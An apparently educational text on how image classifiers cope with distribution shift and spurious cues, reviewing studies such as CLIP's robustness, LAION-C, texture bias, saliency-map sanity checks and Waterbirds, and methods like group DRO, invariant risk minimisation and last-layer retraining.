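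CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in so many ways that the reason for its robustness to distribution shift was unclear. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested the possible causes separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

- To test the captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one model on the pictures with captions and another on the same pictures with class labels. On most of the shifted tests, both lay near the same line, far below CLIP.
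- To test the phrases that CLIP uses for each class, they tried more than a hundred variations. These changed its accuracy but gave no real gain in robustness.
- To test the training method, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart, they examined networks trained in similar ways on ImageNet pictures alone. These had little or no effective robustness.
- For the size of the training set, they relied on earlier work. Taori and colleagues had trained on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet, which lowered accuracy but left the models on the line.

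The remaining possible explanation for CLIP's robustness was the pictures it was trained on. Fang and colleagues trained a network on 15 million Flickr pictures without captions. They then trained it to recognize ImageNet's classes, using only the 1.7 million pictures whose title or description contained exactly one class name. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet, against 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and their captions, and the two were about equally robust. Fang and colleagues argue that captions help indirectly, by letting developers gather a wide variety of pictures without paying anyone to label them.

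Such a model can easily lose its gain in robustness when developers adapt it. When OpenAI fitted a classifier to CLIP's outputs using ImageNet's labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly. Anyone who retrains a robust model on a narrow collection therefore has to test it again.

### Training without drawings

Fang and colleagues showed that the source of the training images affects robustness, but they did not identify which property of the source is responsible. Several popular robustness tests consist of sketches, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet's objects. Such pictures are rare in ImageNet but common on the web. CLIP might do well on these tests because it learned to recognise unfamiliar styles, or because it saw many drawings in training.

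Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested this on LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures. They labelled 19,000 of the pictures by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and used the labels to train classifiers that sorted the rest. At least 7.9% of the pictures were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million pictures each.

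| Training pictures | Accuracy on photograph tests | Accuracy on rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Leaving out the renditions nearly halved accuracy on renditions but made almost no difference on the photograph tests, where the model trained only on photographs was also as robust as the others. These models were much smaller than OpenAI's best and learned from far fewer pictures. But the gap was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million pictures, so it probably holds for larger ones.

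### LAION-C

Li, Klein and colleagues made a similar complaint about ImageNet-C. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that web collections already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so a model trained on them has practised for the test. They wanted distortions too strange to occur on the web and designed six:

- a mosaic, in which small pictures of similar colour replace the tiles of the original
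- "glitches" that shift strips of the picture sideways and separate its colours
- bent vertical lines in place of the original detail
- geometric shapes scattered over the picture
- stickers cut from other pictures
- a checkerboard of brighter and darker squares

Each distortion in LAION-C has five strengths, and the hardest are meant to reduce either people or a standard network to guessing. The test uses 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair, with 273 images in each. Applying every distortion at every strength gives about 131,000 distorted images. On a standard measure of the distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C is about 40 from LAION.

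Nineteen students also took the test in a dark laboratory, where they saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a class. The scores below are accuracies averaged over the five strengths. Guessing would give about 6%.

| Distortion | Best person | Average person | EVA-G, the best model | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
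| Mosaic | 58.0% | 50.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 34.9% | 28.0% |
| Lines | 55.3% | 43.6% | 53.6% | 45.4% | 37.0% | 18.8% |
| Glitches | 78.7% | 71.0% | 70.8% | 65.1% | 46.2% | 20.8% |
| Checkerboard | 63.4% | 53.1% | 97.2% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 23.4% |
| Shapes | 40.4% | 34.3% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 35.7% | 29.1% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 7.0% |
| All six | 55.2% | 47.0% | 67.5% | 54.1% | 50.2% | 19.9% |

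The best model beat the best people overall, mainly because it did better on the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. People did better on mosaics and glitches. The human figures are rough because each student saw only two of the distortions, so about six people judged each one. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and their makers have released much stronger models since.

A network can score poorly on pictures that are still readable. When Li and colleagues trained one large network on these distortions, its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines.

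### Whether web data solved the problem

LAION-C supports the view that broad training data solved much of the problem. Its distortions were new to the models, yet the best model did far better than the ResNet-50. Copies of test images in the training data don't explain CLIP's success. OpenAI found a median overlap of 2.2% between CLIP's training data and its test sets, which rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the training images most similar to the tests, and CLIP still did well.

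The opposing view is that models trained on web data do well on these tests because they have already seen the same kinds of picture, even if not exact copies. The experiment without drawings is the best evidence for this view, and CLIP's results on handwritten digits also support it. CLIP's training data contained almost no images resembling the digits in a classic test, and it read 88% of them correctly, fewer than a very simple classifier working directly on the pixels.

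Both views fit the evidence because they concern different shifts. Training on varied photographs made models perform better on new photographs, including ones unlike any in ImageNet, but helped much less with drawings. CLIP's scores on drawings are weak evidence of how it would handle kinds of pictures its makers never collected. Developers who know what kind of picture is missing can fix the gap by adding it to the training data, but they can't do this for kinds they didn't anticipate. The problem is therefore smaller than in 2018 but still present.

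LAION-C is a better test of how models handle unfamiliar distortions, but its high scores also need careful interpretation. At the strongest setting, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models identify it from the background that is still visible. Models and people also tended to fail on different pictures. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 means identical mistakes, no model scored above about 0.45.

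### Running both tests

Suppose the household-object app for blind people scores 90% on its own test set. The evaluator asks the developer for the original search words, labelling instructions and rules for discarding pictures, and uses them to collect 2,000 new photographs after the developer has finished training. If the app gets 81% of these right, the margin of error is about 1.7 points either way, so the nine-point drop is too large to be chance.

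To find out whether the drop is unusual, the evaluator trains several standard networks on the same data, scores them on both sets, and fits a line to the results. If the line predicts 81% on the new photographs for a model with 90% on the original set, the app has no effective robustness, and a developer who advertises it as especially robust is wrong. If the line predicts 86%, the app is more fragile than other classifiers of the same accuracy. The evaluator can also use the new photographs to check whether the app's confidence still matches its accuracy, since this match often gets worse under a shift.

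The degraded pictures should imitate the faults that users will produce. Blind users can't check focus or lighting, so motion blur and darkness matter for this app and snow hardly does. In a hospital, the relevant changes would come from different scanners and patients. The evaluator should report each severity separately. Suppose the error rates at five levels of motion blur are 12%, 15%, 22%, 38% and 61%. The average, 29.6%, would not show that the app handles mild blur but becomes unreliable between the third and fourth levels. The developer could then have the app measure the blur in each photograph and ask the user to take another if the blur is above the third level.

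## Finding out which cues a classifier relies on

When accuracy drops on new photographs, an evaluator knows that some of what the classifier learned does not generalize, but not which part. The evaluator then has to find the cues the classifier relies on, such as the object's outline, its surface, the background or a logo in the corner. If a cue predicts the label in the training data but not in general, its correlation with the label is called spurious, and a decision rule that relies on it is called a shortcut.

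### Why training rewards any cue that predicts the label

Any cue that makes the correct class more probable lowers the training loss, even if the cue is the water around a boat. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cows and camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. Early in training, the network can identify the animal by its shape with only 85% accuracy. A classifier that uses only the ground and assigns a probability of 95% to the matching animal has an average loss of 0.20, compared with 0.42 for one that uses only the shape and assigns 85% to its answer. The held-out test set has the same mix of pictures, so the classifier that uses the ground scores 95% there too.

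A network that uses both cues can still be wrong. For a cow on sand, the shape favours "cow" by 85 to 15, but the sand favours "camel" by 95 to 5. If the cues are independent, the odds of a cow are (85 ÷ 15) × (5 ÷ 95) = 0.30, or a probability of 23%, so the network answers "camel". This is the best answer for the training collection, but it is wrong on a beach where farmers graze cattle.

A shortcut can also weaken what the network learns about the object. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) blended a handwritten digit that nearly always matched the class into the corner of small photographs. They trained some layers on these pictures and others on clean ones. The early layers contributed to the shortcut's effect mostly by encoding the digit, and the deep layers mostly by losing features that identify the object. No single block of layers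 accounted for the whole effect, so an evaluator can't expect to find a shortcut in one place.

### Animals in unusual places

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave a commercial image-labelling service photographs of cows. For a cow in a pasture, its top labels included "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". To measure the problem on more than three photographs, they used camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal moves past. The background at each camera hardly changes. They trained a network on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at the same locations and on pictures from nine new locations.

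| Input to the classifier | Error at the training locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The mix of species was similar at old and new locations, so it probably does not explain the gap in error rates. Cropping removed most of the background and halved the errors, but the error rate at new locations was still more than double that at old ones. Some background remains inside a crop, and the lighting, camera type and angle also differ between locations. The experiment shows that the classifier relied on something specific to each location, but does not prove that it was the scenery. *WildIng* (2026) still uses these pictures to test whether wildlife classifiers work in a new region.

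### The husky and the wolf

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) contains a well-known demonstration of a background shortcut, which the researchers created deliberately. They chose 20 photographs of wolves and huskies in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on them, using features from an early layer of an existing network. On 60 more photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

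"Why Should I Trust You?" (2016) tested whether people would notice that a classifier relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of its predictions. Eight were right, and the two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without it. The students then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME. This method divides a picture into segments, hides different combinations of them and estimates how much each segment contributes to the prediction.

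| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, although no comparison group answered the questions twice without them. The experiment is not evidence that ordinary networks tell wolves from huskies by snow, because Ribeiro and colleagues built this classifier to do so. Later papers sometimes obscure this. For example, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment as revealing that an Inception network relied on snow.

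*LIMEtree* (2020) also questions the explanation itself. LIME hid each segment by filling it with its average colour, but a patch of snow treated this way still looks like snow. Filling the segments with black instead gave a different explanation. The classifier's behaviour on the 60 extra photographs is better evidence that it used snow than the explanation is.

### How much the background counts

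Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured the effect of backgrounds on networks that nobody had tampered with. They grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and separated each object from its background. Networks trained only on the backgrounds classified 40–50% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing.

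Even if backgrounds contain useful information, a normal network may not depend on it. To test this, Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto a background from another picture. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had an accuracy of 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% when the new background came from the same class, and 76.3% when it came from a random class. Cutting and pasting alone therefore lowered accuracy by 14 points, and only the further six-point drop measures the effect of a misleading background. Comparing only the first and last figures would overstate that effect more than threefold.

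The gap was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 for those trained only on the nine classes. More accurate networks generally had smaller gaps. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a classifier answer with the background's class. They also estimated that for 35% of the pictures, a standard network needed the background to answer correctly, but this is probably too high because it counts errors caused by the pasting.

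Newer networks have the same weakness. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects onto 1,137 scenes and ranked the pairs by how different the object was from the scene's original object. All 35 models they tested, including CLIP, were 9 to 19 points less accurate on the least similar pairs than on the most similar. In a minority of scenes, accuracy rose as the objects became less similar. These were more often rooms and other human surroundings than natural landscapes. The decline also depends on the measure of difference, since distances based on word meanings gave other patterns.

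When Bersch and colleagues removed the objects from the images, six representative models still chose the missing object from 1,000 classes 13.3% of the time. The researchers had filled the holes, under human supervision, using software trained on photographs. Xiao and colleagues had avoided such software because it might learn, for instance, that a hole in a picture of a flower usually holds an insect. Some of the 13.3% could therefore come from hints about the missing object that the software put back.

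### Shape against texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects mostly by their surfaces, such as fur or elephant skin, rather than by their shapes. At the time, many researchers assumed that networks recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. The team used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another while roughly keeping its outlines. For example, it can combine a photograph of a cat with a close-up of elephant skin to produce a cat-shaped figure with an elephant's skin.

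They made 1,280 such pictures from 16 kinds of object, using only source pictures that all four of their networks had recognised, so that any conflict would come from the combination. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The whole study had 97 participants and 48,560 trials over nine experiments, but only ten of the participants took part in the main conflict experiment.

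The measure of interest was

shape bias = answers matching the shape ÷ (answers matching the shape + answers matching the texture)

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The formula ignores answers that match neither cue, and there can be many. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested their own ResNet-50 on the same pictures. The network's answer matched the shape 11.7% of the time and the texture 48.4% of the time, which gives a shape bias of 19.5%. The other 40% of its answers matched neither.

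Geirhos and colleagues then tried to change the bias. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class, and trained a ResNet-50 on these pictures. Its shape bias rose to 81%. In their own tests, it also did better than a ResNet-50 trained on the original pictures on most kinds of distortion, though worse on blurred pictures.

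They attributed the gain to the use of shape, but their results on ImageNet-C fit that explanation poorly. The network trained only on repainted pictures had a mean corruption error of 77.3%, no better than the ordinary network's 76.7%. A network trained on both repainted and ordinary pictures had an error of 69.3%. If shape bias made networks robust, training on repainted pictures alone should also have lowered the error.

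Hermann and colleagues showed that the texture bias comes mainly from the training pictures and how developers alter them, not from the design of convolutional networks. When they trained networks to classify pictures with conflicting shapes and textures by shape, the networks learned shape at least as easily as they learned texture when trained to classify by texture. Standard training uses random crops, which often cut off part of the object's outline. Replacing them with central crops raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Adding colour changes, blur and noise, together with larger crops and longer training, raised it to 62.2%, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

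### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the conflict experiment was flawed in three ways:

- The "texture" also carried colour and pieces of outline. A repainted boat could contain recognisable parts of chairs.
- Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so the picture contained much more evidence for the texture's class.
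- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) supports the point about outlines with examples of repainted pictures whose texture contains visible shapes. A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues supports the point about the background, because the networks' texture bias was weaker when an object's silhouette was filled with a texture and the background was left white. Geirhos and colleagues also told another group of people to ignore shape, but the group still often answered by shape. That control does not settle the objection about icons, because the answer screen stayed the same.

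Burgert and colleagues also object that preferring one of two conflicting cues is different from relying on that cue in ordinary photographs. They therefore weakened one cue at a time. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. They suppressed overall shape by cutting the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape (the outlines of parts) by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. They removed colour by converting the picture to grey. Twenty people took the same test, with class names on the buttons instead of icons. The figures below are the share of normal accuracy that remained after each change.

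| | Without overall shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Losing local shape hurt the standard ResNet-50 far more than losing texture did. If the network had used only texture, shuffling should have done little harm, since each piece keeps its texture. But the two treatments were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues measured that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates a grid of false edges unlike anything in the training photographs. So the 80% and the 28% can't be compared directly, and the 80% probably overstates how well the network does without texture. Comparing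 rows is safer because every row used the same pictures.

The evidence supports a narrower claim about texture than the original title suggests. Standard ImageNet networks follow texture when style transfer makes it conflict with shape, and Hermann and colleagues reproduced that result. But this is not a fixed property of convolutional networks, and it does not prove that they ignore shape in ordinary photographs. Both sets of experiments show that the networks of 2018 depended on small local details much more than people do. A variant of ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels still reached a top-5 accuracy of 86.4% on ImageNet, against 92.9% for the full network, so local detail alone was enough for most of the full network's accuracy.

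Relying on texture is not always a fault. When Burgert and colleagues trained networks on satellite images, texture mattered most, which makes sense for fields and housing. Colour mattered more on several medical datasets than on everyday photographs. An evaluator therefore needs an expert to decide which cues are legitimate for the task.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of a picture that affected a prediction. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much a class's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Heat maps are easy to make and look convincing, so Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests of whether heat maps depend on the network. In one, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels. Either change should alter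 a heat map that reflects what the network learned.

Plain gradients and a method called Grad-CAM passed a test of whether their maps change when the network's weights are made random. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without any training. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave maps in which the outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network had been made random, so a person judging them by eye could easily think they were still informative.

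A heat map method can pass those tests and still be bad at finding shortcuts. In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on hand X-rays in which every picture of a child before puberty had a hospital tag. Real hospital X-rays can contain similar markers. Adding the tag to other pictures changed the networks' answer to "before puberty" in more than 85% of cases, which confirmed that they relied on it. Heat maps highlighted the tag when it was in the picture, but they also often highlighted it for normal networks that ignored it. They also failed when the cue was a blurred background instead of a visible object.

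In the same study, 200 people used explanations to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. No method led them to reject the faulty classifiers reliably when they hadn't been told about a possible shortcut, and only TCAV helped when they had. TCAV measures how strongly a concept, such as stripes, affects the prediction of a class, but the user has to name the concept first. The students in the husky experiment did better, probably because snow filled part of the pictures they saw and the researchers asked them how the classifier told the animals apart. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way of scoring explanations and argues that some may detect unknown cues.

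### Comparing the tools

Counterfactual images, which differ from an original in one respect, give more direct evidence than heat maps. If adding a tag to an image changes the prediction, the classifier is using the tag. Developers can also suppress a whole kind of cue, as Burgert and colleagues did. Another method is to test the classifier on rare groups where the usual cue and the label disagree, such as cows on sand.

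| Tool | What it measures | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Which parts of a picture affect the score | The method ignores the network, the cue has no clear location, or the cue is absent from the pictures inspected |
| Counterfactual images | Whether changing one thing changes the answer | The edit leaves traces or changes something else as well |
| Cue suppression | How much accuracy depends on a kind of cue | Some of the cue remains, or the damage itself confuses the network |
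| Rare groups | Accuracy where cue and label disagree | The group is very small, or differs in other ways such as lighting |

These tools work best when the evaluator already suspects a particular cue, except for cue suppression, which covers broad kinds of cue. A heat map can suggest a cue to test, and tests on counterfactual images or a rare group can confirm that the classifier relies on it. Finding no reliance on one cue does not rule out reliance on others.

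Suppose the app that names household objects for blind people recognises 900 of 1,000 photographs of soap, and heat maps often highlight the sink. The evaluator sorts the photographs by whether the soap is beside a sink. The app gets 874 of the 950 sink photographs right (92%), but only 26 of the 50 taken elsewhere (52%). With so few photographs, the 52% figure has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the gap is real but its size is uncertain.

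The evaluator then cuts the soap out of the sink photographs and pastes it onto new backgrounds. If accuracy is 85% on other sinks and 60% on bedroom tables, pasting lowers accuracy by seven points and the change of background lowers it by another 25. Finally, the evaluator tests 200 photographs of sinks without soap. If the app labels 70 of them "soap", it partly detects sinks, and its developers need photographs of soap in other places and of sinks without soap.

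### Multimodal models in 2025 and 2026

Training on varied web data has reduced some of the reliance found in 2018. In the suppression tests, for example, CLIP's results nearly matched people's. But CLIP still loses accuracy on unrelated backgrounds in the pasted-object tests, and multimodal models, which take pictures and text together and answer in words, make similar mistakes when asked about pictures.

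Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for mistakes caused by misleading cues among questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. Examples include assuming it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella in the sun, and assuming a person walking with ski poles is skiing. For each suspected cue, they generated pictures of the same scene with and without it, and kept the cue if accuracy differed by at least 30 points for at least one of three models. None of 15 models scored above 37.9% on the remaining 124 questions, where guessing would be expected to score 40.7%.

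That score exaggerates the problem, because the researchers chose questions that had fooled GPT-4o. The generated pictures are a somewhat fairer test. On those containing the misleading cue, the best model, o4-mini, scored 51.5%, against 82.0% on ordinary questions. The test also doesn't show how common such errors are. GPT-4o got 11,225 of 55,911 questions wrong, and people confirmed a misleading cue in 194 of them, under 2% of its errors. GPT-4o had made the first selection, so other cases may have been missed. Telling GPT-4o to watch for misleading features raised its score on the 124 questions from 16.1% to 41.9%, still about the level of guessing. The companies have since released much stronger models.

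Written words can be a misleading cue too. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that used a line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" on it. When prompted to name the animal they could see, six of seven models output "dog" in all 50 trials, in both English and Chinese. The seventh, Grok 4 Fast, output "cat" 12 times in English and never in Chinese. The picture might have had more influence if it had been a detailed photograph instead of a line drawing.

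*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) measured how much models rely on a picture and on a sentence by giving them one of each that disagreed slightly about the same quantity. If the picture shows 0.60, the sentence gives 0.70 and the model answers 0.69, the picture has a weight of 0.1. The ideal weight depends on how accurately the model reads each source alone. The models' average weights on the picture ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, while the ideal weights ranged from 0.15 to 0.54. Some models came close to the ideal, but the two worst at reading the picture gave it even less weight than their poor reading justified.

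Making models larger may not prevent such errors. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that false statements caused by spurious correlations persisted as language models grew, and that checking a model's confidence did not reliably catch them.

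## Training classifiers not to use misleading cues

When an evaluator shows that a classifier relies on a misleading cue, its developers can collect more photographs in which the cue is wrong or change how they train it. Since 2019 researchers have proposed many such training changes and often compare them on Waterbirds, an artificial image dataset in which the background is the misleading cue.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

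In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

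| Group | Training pictures | Share | Accuracy of a rule that uses only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |

A classifier that used only the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 pictures correctly, an average accuracy of 95%. Its worst-group accuracy would be 0%, because it would mislabel every bird shown against an unusual background.

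To measure the rare groups reliably, Sagawa and colleagues put equal numbers of each kind of bird on each background in the test set. They calculated average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training had 97.0% average accuracy and 63.7% accuracy on its worst group.

### Reweighting and group DRO

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the pictures, which is the same as

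ordinary loss = sum over groups of (group's share of the pictures × group's average loss)

The simplest remedy, reweighting, counts every group equally:

reweighted loss = sum of the groups' average losses ÷ number of groups

One waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to deep networks, looks only at the group that is doing worst:

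group DRO loss = largest of the groups' average losses

The three formulas can favour different networks. Suppose three networks have these average losses:

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.50 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary loss | **0.06** | 0.11 | 0.30 |
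| Reweighted loss | 0.54 | **0.24** | 0.31 |
| Group DRO loss | 1.50 | 0.60 | **0.35** |

Network A, which seems to rely mostly on the background, has the lowest ordinary loss, network B has the lowest reweighted loss, and network C has the lowest group DRO loss.

Group DRO gives each group a weight. During training, it raises the weights of the groups with high losses, rescales the weights to add up to one, and multiplies each picture's gradient step by its group's weight. This adds less than 5% to the training time.

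Group DRO does little once the network has memorised its training pictures, a weakness that Byrd and Lipton had found in reweighting. With standard settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9% but made no difference on a collection of celebrity faces.

Sagawa and colleagues stopped the network from memorising by making the usual penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger. Group DRO then reached 84.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. With ordinary training, the same penalty lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.3%, because a network that can't fit every picture misclassifies the rare ones first. They also added C ÷ √(group size) to each group's loss, since networks overfit small groups more. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. This change raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 90.5% but lowered its average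 accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

The final comparison covered three tasks, with the best settings for each method. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

| Task | Misleading cue | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| Blond or dark hair (CelebA) | Gender | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
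| Whether one sentence contradicts another (MultiNLI) | Words such as "never" | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Reweighting did nearly as well as group DRO on the two image tasks but slightly reduced performance on the text task. On Waterbirds, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by almost 28 points and lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points. If the mix of birds is the same in use, the classifier will therefore be less accurate overall.

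Both methods need a group label on every training picture, so someone has to name the cue in advance and mark where it occurs. Imperfect labels can still help. In a test on the celebrity faces, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, against 86.7% with the true groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

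### Invariant risk minimisation

Some developers don't know the cue but have training data from several places. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a method for this case. If cows stand on grass in 80% of one country's pictures and 90% of another's, the link between cows and grass varies, while the shape of a cow does not. The method looks for features on which a single final classifier is the best possible one in every source of data, or "environment". Its practical version minimises

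sum over environments of (loss + λ × slope²)

The slope measures how fast an environment's loss would change if all the network's scores were scaled up slightly. It is zero when the network's confidence is right for that environment. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The label depended on whether the digit was below five, but they flipped it a quarter of the time, so the digit predicted the label with 75% accuracy. Colour predicted it with 80% accuracy in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test environment the relationship reversed, and colour predicted the label with only 10% accuracy.

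A network that uses only colour does best on the pooled training data if it is 85% confident. It is then overconfident in the first environment, with a slope of 0.087, and underconfident in the second, with a slope of −0.087. A network that uses only the digit, with 75% confidence, has a slope of zero in both environments. Without the penalty, the digit network's total loss is higher, 1.12 against 0.85, so it is the better choice only if λ is above about 19.

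| Training | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Invariant risk minimization needs no group labels, but it requires a record of which environment each picture came from, and the strength of the cue has to differ between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee only for linear models and said that they could not extend it to nonlinear ones. Later tests found failures even on coloured digits. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tried two ways of dividing the digits into environments, and in both the method did no better than ordinary training. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found further variants of the coloured digits on which the practical version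 of the method fails.

### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used a network's own mistakes to guess which pictures are exceptions. They train an ordinary network for a short time and list the training pictures that it gets wrong. They then train a second network with extra copies of those pictures:

second-stage loss = λ × (sum of losses on listed pictures) + (sum of losses on the others)

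Suppose the first network misclassifies 40 of the 56 waterbirds on land, 60 of the 184 landbirds on water and 46 of the other 4,555 birds. If λ is 50, waterbirds on land rise from 1.2% to 17% of the examples in the second round. The first network has to stop training early, because a fully trained one could get every training picture right and leave the list of errors empty. Mislabelled pictures will often be on the list too, so the method can amplify labelling mistakes.

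Across two image tasks, including Waterbirds, and two text tasks, the method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. The gain closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. The method needs no group labels on the training data, but Liu and colleagues found them essential on a small validation set, where they used them to choose λ and the length of the first round.

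### Retraining only the last layer

A network that classifies birds by the background may still have learned to recognise the birds themselves. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of the Waterbirds dataset that differed in how often the background matched the bird, then tested the networks on images with the usual backgrounds and with plain grey ones.

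| Share of training birds on the matching background | Worst-group accuracy, usual backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

On grey backgrounds the three networks were almost equally good, so even the one that had never seen a bird in an unusual place had learned what birds look like. (The ordinary result of 73.8% is ten points above the one that Sagawa and colleagues reported, so it is safer to compare methods within a paper than across papers.)

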